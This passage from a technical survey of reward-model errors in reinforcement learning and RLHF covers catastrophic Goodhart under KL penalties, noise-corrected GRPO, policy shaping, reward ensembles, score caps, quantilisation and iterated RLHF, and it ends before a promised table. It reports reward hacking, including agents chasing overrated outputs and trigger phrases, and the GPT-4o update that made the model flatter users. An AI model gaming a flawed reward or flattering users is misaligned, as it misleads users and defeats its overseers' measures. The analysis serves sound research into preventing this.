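The paper's example has three states, which we can picture as being at home, queueing at a restaurant and eating. A person at home who tries to join the queue succeeds half the time. From the queue they can move on to the meal or stay put, and after the meal they go home. If the true rewards for the three states are 0, −1 and 9 per step, the best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of 2 per step.

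Relative to being at home, being in the queue has a long-run value of 4 and eating has a long-run value of 7. If people's comparisons follow these values and connect all the states, the best-fitting reward model scores home at 0, the queue at 4 and eating at 7. An agent that keeps moving spends half its time at home and a quarter in each of the other states, so its average score is 2.75. Standing in the queue forever scores 4 per step, so an agent that optimises the learned model does that, never eats, and earns a true reward of −1 per step. The theorem holds for every meal reward above a modest threshold, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

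The result depends on those premises. If people judged each state only by its immediate reward, the fitted scores would be right. The result also assumes that the agent fully maximises the learned reward, whereas real training starts from a particular policy and changes it gradually. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) bases its reply on this second point, proving that some errors do no harm under policy-gradient training, including errors on outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produces.

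Some errors even help, because a reward model that wrongly gives mediocre outputs low scores can keep the agent from settling on them early and getting stuck there for a long time. A bad output with an undeservedly middling score, meanwhile, can slow learning even if it never becomes the agent's most likely output. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly judges a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it induces, and derives regret bounds for a simplified class of reward functions.

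### When a KL penalty fails

If a reward model is reliable near the starting policy, a penalty on KL divergence from that policy should keep the agent where the scores are reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Their main assumption is that scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They also assume that the true reward is light-tailed, so the extreme scores come from errors.

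An agent can then raise its average score by at least 10 by making a fraction 10/t of its answers score above t. The resulting KL divergence is roughly that fraction times the logarithm of the factor by which such answers have become more likely. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where the chance is e^−t.

| Score to exceed | Share of answers above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
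|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, raising the average score by 10 takes a KL divergence of about 10, however the agent does it. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero as the agent chooses rarer and more extreme answers. Nearly all its other answers stay the same, so the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

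They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound.

Whether the error in the score is independent of true quality matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In one counterexample, true quality is normally distributed and the score is exact, except that middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean, get a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Answers that score at least 1 have an average true quality of 0.74. Among answers that score at least 4, the average is only 0.32, because more than 99% are middling answers with large positive errors. Stricter selection thus lowers true quality even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

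Kwa and colleagues doubt that current reward models meet the heavy-tail premise. They examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Their theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is more likely to come from dependence between error and true reward.

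Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested whether training finds such policies when the tails are heavy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, and made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 1 remains 1, while a score of 2 becomes 256. This doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the altered reward model would do as well as the original on any test of pairwise accuracy.

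With the altered scores, a stronger reward model's rating of the policy rose and then collapsed as the KL divergence grew. A different penalty, which more strongly discourages large changes in the probability of any answer, largely prevented the collapse. The heavy tails were deliberate, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that ordinary reward models have the problem.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

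In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI reported in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

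A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign that an answer was helpful, but people also give one to answers that please them. Adding this signal to the reward can shift the best-scoring behaviour towards pleasing answers, even if the main reward model is as accurate as before. OpenAI's account does not include a curve of true reward against training, so we cannot tell from it whether a shorter run would have avoided the problem or whether the combined reward rewarded flattery from the start.

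## Estimating how often the supervisor is wrong and correcting for it

A designer who knows how often a supervisor errs can correct for its mistakes without knowing which judgments are wrong. One method changes the reward so that the errors cancel out on average. Another treats the supervisor's judgments as advice and gives them more weight the more reliable the supervisor is. Both methods suit random errors but can fail badly when the supervisor's reliability depends on what it is judging.

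### Undoing a known error rate

With a noisy verifier, a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate, FP. A right answer earns 1 − FN, which is the same as FP + J. The two averages should be 0 and 1, so subtracting FP and dividing by J restores them:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

With FP at 0.1 and FN at 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of 9/7, or about 1.29, and a rejected answer gets −1/7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.

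The correction fixes only the average reward and makes each individual mistake larger. For example, a wrongly accepted answer now gets 1.29 instead of 1. For right answers, the variance of the corrected reward is FN(1 − FN)/J², which grows quickly as J shrinks. The last column of the table gives the number of verdicts on right answers needed to bring the standard error of their average corrected reward down to 0.1.

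| FP | FN | J | Accepted answer gets | Rejected answer gets | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 267 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 2,500 |

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) brought this correction into reinforcement learning from research on mislabelled training data. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples Q-learning needs is proportional to 1/J².

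They also extended the correction to more than two reward levels. A confusion matrix lists, for each true reward, the probability of observing each reward. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the list of true reward levels gives the corrected rewards. Suppose the levels are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent observes the true one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The corrected rewards are then −1.43, 0 and 1.43. With two levels, the method reduces to the formula above, and J is the determinant of the matrix.

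The subtraction matters most in tasks with many steps. In CartPole, a standard test where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every step earns +1. Wang and colleagues added noise that turned some of these rewards into −1. If more than half the rewards change sign, the average reward per step is negative, and the agent does best by letting the pole fall immediately. At one of their heavier noise settings, a deep Q-learning agent scored 17 out of 200 with the noisy rewards and 189 with corrected ones.

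The agents in that comparison did not know the error rates, so they estimated them by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same state, treating the most common one as the truth, and counting how often the others differed. This works only if the true reward for an action never varies. It also misses persistent errors. With the dead sensor in the robot's corridor, the most common reading at the goal is 0, so the estimated error rate is zero.

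Correction with estimated rates raised the combined score on five Atari games by more than 80% at error rates of both 10% and 30%. At 30%, however, about 70% of the improvement came from one game, *Carnival*, and the correction lowered the score in *Seaquest* from 409 to 262.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Correcting the rewards in this way has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction's shift and scaling. For example, if a group's rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, the corrected rewards are 1.29, 1.29, −0.14, −0.14. Their mean is 0.57 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, the same as without the correction.

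El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore changed the divisor as well. The usual divisor is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which includes the variation that the verifier's own errors add. They estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting that part:

true variance ≈ variance of corrected rewards − [m · FN(1 − FN) + (1 − m) · FP(1 − FP)] / J²

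Here m is the group's average corrected reward. If half the answers are right and the error rates are again 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of about 0.505. Errors account for 0.255 of this, and the remaining 0.25 is the variance of the true rewards. Dividing by the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5, restores the average gap between right and wrong answers to 2.0, the value for a perfect verifier. Without the correction, the gap was 1.41.

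Gupta and Joshi describe applying the correction after group normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues' algorithm instead corrects the rewards first and then replaces the divisor used in normalisation. Either order prevents normalisation from cancelling the correction. In small groups the estimated variance can be negative, so the algorithm sets a minimum value for it. Groups in which nearly every answer is right remain a problem, because their true variance is close to zero and dividing by a tiny estimate magnifies the remaining noise.

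Most of the experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In this variant, the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, so every advantage grew by the same factor. The correction therefore strengthened the reward relative to the KL penalty but left the ranking of the answers and the balance between questions unchanged. At J = 0.7, cutting the penalty's weight by 30% and raising the learning rate by 43% would give the same update. The correction can still help, because under a KL penalty a noisy verifier leaves the model closer to its starting policy than an accurate one would.

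### What the corrections gained

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, after training with Dr. GRPO. With error-free rewards, Qwen reached 74.3% and Llama 65.7%.

| Source of the errors | FP | FN | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected at random | 10% | 20% | Qwen3-0.6B | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Injected at random | 10% | 20% | Llama-3.2-1B | 59.8% | 71.0% |
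| Injected at random | 40% | 50% | Qwen3-0.6B | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.1 | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.1 | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

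Every comparison in the table favours the correction, but some of the differences may be due to chance. With 10% and 20% injected errors, Llama did better with corrected rewards than with error-free ones, although the correction can at best restore the error-free update. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

Another comparison suggests how much results vary between runs. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra, correcting the rewards in standard GRPO without changing the divisor leaves the updates the same, yet accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. This difference of 3.65 points is more likely to be run-to-run variation, although they take it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. Qwen's gains with both reward models are smaller than this difference.

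To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training questions, altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. This gave 747 right and 747 wrong solutions. Their bound for the number needed of each kind is

m ≥ 2 log(4/η) / (δ²J²)

where δ is the relative error allowed in J and η is the chance of exceeding it. Estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 450 solutions of each kind at J = 0.7, and about 22,000 at J = 0.1. The worst verifiers therefore need the most labelled data, as well as the most training. The estimate also comes from altered solutions rather than the model's own mistakes, and from before training, so it can become outdated as the model's answers change.

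*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two corrections. The backward correction is the unbiased estimate above and requires both error rates. The forward correction reweights the terms of the update so that, on average, it points in the same direction as the error-free update. It requires only the false negative rate.

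Knowing only the false negative rate, FN, can be enough to correct the rewards. If FN is 0.2, each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and each rejected answer gets −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, whatever the false positive rate, FP. Wrong answers average −J, which is −0.7 if FP is 0.1. As long as J is positive, an unknown FP changes the size of the penalty on wrong answers but not its direction. These weights also stay between −1 and 1, whereas the backward correction's rewards grow without limit as J approaches zero. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

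They estimate the false negative rate during training with an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. The language model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 were right, which suggests that about 100 of the 400 were right. If all the accepted answers are right too, the checker rejected about 100 of 700 right answers, a false negative rate of about 14%.

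Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Errors that depend on the question or the answer

These corrections turn each verdict into a fixed number, so a wrong answer accepted because it contains a trigger phrase still gets the same reward as a right answer to the same question. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either group's method against an exploitable false positive.

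Wrong answer keys cause a related problem. Suppose 80% of the keys in a dataset are right and the checker makes no other mistakes. On questions with wrong keys, J is −0.3, as in the earlier example where the wrong key matched 30% of the model's wrong answers. If the model is right equally often on both kinds of question, the average rates are 20% false negatives and 6% false positives, so the overall J is 0.74. Dividing by 0.74 makes every update about 35% larger, including the updates that teach the model the wrong keys. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's finding that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when keys copied the model's own mistakes.

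A method that looks at the content of an answer could in principle do better. VRPO (Zhu et al., 2026) trains the value model, which predicts how much reward to expect, to pick out key words and filter noise from the reward. It outperformed GRPO and proximal policy optimisation on dialogue, mathematics and science questions. VRPO doesn't require error rates, but the value model still has to learn which parts of the reward are noise.

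### Treating the supervisor as an adviser

When the environment also gives a task reward, the agent can keep the supervisor's judgements out of the reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that treats a trainer's labels as evidence about which action is best.

Suppose a trainer labels each of the robot's steps "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C, the trainer's consistency. If a step really is the best one, the probability of m approving and n disapproving labels is proportional to C^m (1 − C)^n. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to C^n (1 − C)^m. When neither possibility is more likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides the first expression by the sum of the two. Common factors cancel, leaving only the surplus of approving labels, Δ = m − n:

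P(the step is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose C is 0.8 and the trainer mistakenly approves a step left from the middle of the corridor. With Δ = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance that left is the correct move. One disapproving label lowers this to 50%, a second to 20% and a third to about 6%. Each label multiplies or divides the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, so a few correct labels outweigh the mistake.

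Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from the environment. If the robot has learned from experience that left has a 10% chance of being best and right has a 90% chance, the one mistaken label gives weights of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for left and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for right. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights make the robot step left 31% of the time. A robot with no experience would step left 80% of the time, so the same mistake does the most harm early in training.

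Approval is never a reward, so the robot cannot collect it by pacing back and forth, as it could with the faulty shaping rule. Griffith and colleagues saw such loops in a method they used for comparison, which turned labels into extra rewards. In their version of the game *Frogger*, the agent could circle forever if approval was worth more than 1 point.

### Consistency and frequency

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger* with a simulated trainer, averaging the results over 500 runs of 300 episodes each. The scores below show the improvement over learning without a trainer, where 1 is the maximum possible reward.

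| Steps labelled | Labels correct | Advise, *Pac-Man* | Advise, *Frogger* | Extra reward, *Pac-Man* | Extra reward, *Frogger* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.00 |

A trainer who labelled a tenth of the steps and was always right helped much more than one who labelled every step and was right 55% of the time. This supports the view that consistency matters more than frequency, but the rare trainer also supplied about 14 times as much information, averaged over all steps. A binary label carries 1 bit of information if it is always right, and about 0.007 bits if it is right 55% of the time. A trainer who labelled every step and was right about 68% of the time would have supplied about as much information as the rare trainer, but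 Griffith and colleagues did not test one.

Advise also had an advantage over the other methods, because it received the true value of C while they kept settings tuned for a perfect trainer. When the true C was 0.8 and Advise assumed 0.55, it learned little faster than an agent with no trainer. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a bad policy when labels are rare. At C = 1 a single label rules out the alternatives, and in a state the trainer seldom sees, a second label may never arrive to correct it.

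### Learning how reliable each trainer is

The designer rarely knows a trainer's consistency, C, in advance, and it varies between trainers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise to estimate C for each trainer during training.

Their method alternates between two estimates. It first combines the agent's experience with the labels to estimate the probability P that an action is best. It then estimates the trainer's consistency from how well the labels agree with that belief:

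C = [P × approving labels + (1 − P) × disapproving labels] / all labels

If P is 0.9 and the trainer has approved the action once and disapproved of it three times, the estimate is (0.9 + 0.3)/4, or 0.3. After repeating the two steps, the method averages the results over the states the agent visits, giving more weight to states with more labels and larger learned values.

An estimate of C below 0.5 means that the trainer is wrong more often than right, but the agent can still learn from the trainer's labels. At C = 0.2, each approving label divides the odds by 4, so the agent learns as much from this trainer as from one with C = 0.8. The correction formula also works when J is negative, because dividing by J then reverses the verdicts.

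Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers for *Pac-Man*, with consistencies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, each labelling a fifth of the steps. The estimated consistencies converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without trainers or one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with a single trainer, assuming the wrong consistency severely reduced performance.

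The environment's reward allows the agent to recognise a misleading trainer. With only two actions, an honest trainer who thinks left is best and a dishonest one who knows right is best could give the same labels, so the agent can't tell them apart until it has earned some task reward itself.

Advise and its extension by Yamagata and colleagues count labels separately for every state and action, which is impossible when states are continuous, as a robot arm's joint angles are. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network that generalises from labelled states to similar ones. Their method treats the trainer's labels as evidence about a hidden variable, whether the action was really best. In simulation, it matched or outperformed the alternatives on average across several settings.

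### Filtering out suspect labels

Without a task reward, the agent can judge labels by comparing them with one another. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) builds on Deep COACH, an algorithm that uses a trainer's +1 or −1 labels directly as advantages. It adds a classifier, trained beforehand on a few dozen labels known to be correct, that predicts which label the trainer should have given.

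For each batch, the algorithm ranks the labels by how much they disagree with the classifier. If 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps the 70% that agree best. It also reverses some of the labels that disagree most, since a wrong binary label becomes correct when reversed. The agent and the classifier then both train on the kept and reversed labels.

Li and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a grid world with a locked door and a simulated moon landing, using a scripted trainer that gave a limited number of labels. Their method outperformed Deep COACH on all three tasks when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. At 40%, its performance on CartPole was unstable, and its lander scored below the threshold for success.

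Plain Deep COACH also learned CartPole at 40% noise when given unlimited labels, though slowly. The filter therefore mainly reduces the number of labels needed, as expected when errors are random and most labels are correct.

The classifier has to keep learning during training. In CartPole at 30% noise, a fixed classifier became less accurate as the agent reached new states, but one that kept learning raised the share of correct labels in the filtered batches to about 95%. When the initial labels also had errors, the method still worked at 10% or 20% noise but began to deteriorate at 30%.

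These experiments assume that the designer knows the error rate and that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If a trainer keeps making the same mistake in one kind of state, the classifier can learn that mistake. It would then predict the wrong labels and might reverse the occasional correct one. Li and colleagues leave situation-dependent errors to future work.

### A trainer who is wrong only in certain states

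Suppose a trainer watches a robot through several cameras. One camera shows a mirror image, so the trainer confuses left with right. The trainer's labels are correct 10% of the time with the mirrored camera and 95% of the time with the others. If a tenth of the labels come from the mirrored camera, the trainer's overall consistency is 0.865.

An agent that uses this average everywhere will be confidently wrong in the mirrored area, even though its overall estimate of C is accurate. Five labels on the correct step there will include, on average, four more disapprovals than approvals. Each surplus disapproval divides the odds that the step is correct by 0.865/0.135, or about 6.4, so the agent comes to believe at odds of about 1,700 to 1 that the correct step is wrong. Further labels make it more certain, and it then needs even stronger evidence from the environment to change its choice.

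Estimating consistency separately for each camera would solve the problem. If C is 0.1 in the mirrored area, the same four surplus disapprovals favour the correct step by about 6,600 to 1. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating consistency for groups of states as future work, and El Mansouri and colleagues propose the same for error rates on different kinds of question.

However, splitting the questions into smaller groups requires more labelled data in total. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, ten groups, each with a J of 0.7, would need about 4,500 correct and 4,500 incorrect solutions with labels. That is ten times as many as a single group would need. If each question is its own group, someone has to find the right answer to measure the error rate, and could then use it to correct the answer key.

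The designer also has to know which property the errors depend on. For verifiers, difficulty is an obvious candidate, since one verifier described earlier rejected correct answers mostly on hard questions. A designer is less likely to suspect a mirrored camera before comparing the trainer's reliability across cameras. If the agent discovers a new trigger phrase during training, the designer will have no group for it and therefore no measured error rate.

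## Limiting how hard the agent optimises a doubtful reward

The corrections in the last section require a measured error rate. Without one, a designer can still limit how hard the agent optimises the supervisor's scores. Every such limit depends on an assumption about where the scores are trustworthy, and it fails where that assumption is wrong.

### Staying near the starting policy

With a KL penalty, the agent maximises

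average score − β · KL(policy, starting policy)

where β is the penalty's weight. For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective is

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 79.9% of the time, a good one 20% of the time, and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

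| β | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 58.6% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 39.8% | 52.8% | 7.4% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 15.8% | 48.3% | 35.8% | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 2.86 | −0.87 |

As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks near β = 0.6 and then collapses. The penalty works as long as overrated answers are rare under the starting policy and their scores are not too inflated. Rarity alone gives little protection at low β, because at β = 0.25 a score of 3 multiplies an answer's weight by about 160,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that no value of β is safe when the errors are heavy-tailed.

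The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β that is safe with one reward model may be too low for another that ranks answers identically.

Early stopping relies on the same belief, but the designer ends training early instead of penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. The measured score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked, so the designer must either check the true reward occasionally or stop well before the expected peak.

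Both methods restrict good changes along with bad ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that the answers people compared often did not come from the starting policy. The reward model may therefore be unreliable even when the KL penalty keeps the agent close to that policy.

### Trusting scores on which several models agree

If reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores in two cautious ways:

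worst-case score = lowest score from any model
variance-penalised score = mean score − λ · variance of the scores

The table applies both rules to three answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B, off the topic | 0.9, 1.0, 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C, padded with lists | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

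The mean ranks B above A because one model badly overrates B, while both cautious scores rank A above B. Neither cautious score helps with C, because all three models overrate it.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model method, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model providing the true reward. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final true reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

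In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it only when they also added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered performance. An ensemble can therefore let the agent move further from its starting policy before true performance falls.

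Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the reward models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

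Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest models, answers chosen by the pretraining-varied ensemble beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

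Even the varied ensembles of reward models shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so the data showed no obvious preference for them. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and lost numerical detail when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same way on answers far from their training data. If so, the models' agreement is weakest as evidence on those answers, where the designer most needs it.

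Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which the models share most of their weights or the designer averages the weights of several models into one. These methods may leave the models with more errors in common.

### Capping the score

A designer who expects false scores to be extreme can cap all scores. With a cap of 1 in the three-answer example, the overrated answer scores no more than the good one. At β = 0.25, the policy then gives the good answer 92.7% of the time and the overrated one 0.5%, which raises the average true reward from −0.87 to 0.92.

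A cap also rules out the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which raise the average score through a tiny number of enormous scores. However, it removes any incentive to improve answers that already reach the cap, and it does not correct false scores within the permitted range. For example, the robot in the shower received a reward of 1, which was also the maximum for honest work.

A smoother option is to pass each score through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score). Raising a score from 0 to 1 then adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. This weakens the incentive to seek extreme scores in reinforcement learning. It doesn't change the result of best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring answer, because the ranking stays the same.

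### Sampling from the best share of a trusted distribution

Quantilisation limits how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is under a trusted distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this idea from its researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer chooses the trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. The agent ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

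Each action in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the agent never takes any other action. If harm is never negative, no action's contribution to the expected harm can grow by more than that factor:

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

With q = 10%, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, however wrong the scores are. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful.

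In the example with three answers, the top 10% of the starting policy consists of the overrated answer (0.1%) and good answers (9.9%). The quantiliser therefore gives the overrated answer 1% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.98. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 1.6 if it picks evenly among the good answers. The penalised policy at β = 0.4 has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a true reward of only 0.12, because the penalty let the probability of the overrated answer grow more than 300-fold. If q were 0.1% instead of 10%, the quantiliser would always give the overrated answer.

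The bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If that distribution causes a disaster once in a thousand actions, a quantiliser with q = 1% may cause one once in ten actions. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a related condition for learning from a teacher. The teacher's reward function may omit some possible failures, but should not omit the mistakes the teacher often makes.

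MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the factors multiply, so five separate choices with q = 10% could make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely.

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilisation to persistently corrupt rewards, where two corrupt states can cost a reward-maximising agent almost everything. Their agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose at most k of n states are corrupt, the agent can stay wherever it likes, and high rewards are plentiful. With the best choice of δ,

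average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 32 states reach it. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of settling in the corrupt state, and otherwise earns at least 0.97 per step, so its average regret is at most about 0.06.

The agent has to randomise over different sources of reward, because occasional random actions do not help if most of them lead back to the same corrupt state. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser that accepted somewhat lower scores could include many winning routes.

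Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. With four goal tiles, a Q-learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009 per step, while the quantilisers earned 0.67 to 0.77. With a single goal tile, the quantilisers earned only 0.05 to 0.38, depending on the threshold. Results varied widely between runs, since an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there.

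Everitt and colleagues also give a version for tasks in which the agent cannot stay in one rewarding state. This version has a similar bound but requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Reward models that follow the agent

The methods so far keep the agent where a fixed reward model is more likely to be right. Another approach updates the reward model as the agent changes. In iterated RLHF, the designer trains the agent, collects new judgements of its answers, retrains the reward model and repeats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback on instruction-following.

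Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences, but performance gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far the agent could improve. Policies that started from a later point often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even though the reward models had improved.

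New judgements help only if they are right about the agent's new behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that an evaluator and an agent that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots.

R2M, which Huang and colleagues published in January 2026, updates the reward model without new labels. The reward model takes as input both the answer and the agent's hidden states, the internal numbers the agent computes while processing the answer. After each training step, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats them as preferred and rejected, and retrains a small part of the reward model on these pairs. It also trains the reward model to separate the scores of answers to the same prompt more sharply.

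The table shows length-corrected win rates for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers against a reference model's. The baseline, RLOO, is related to GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

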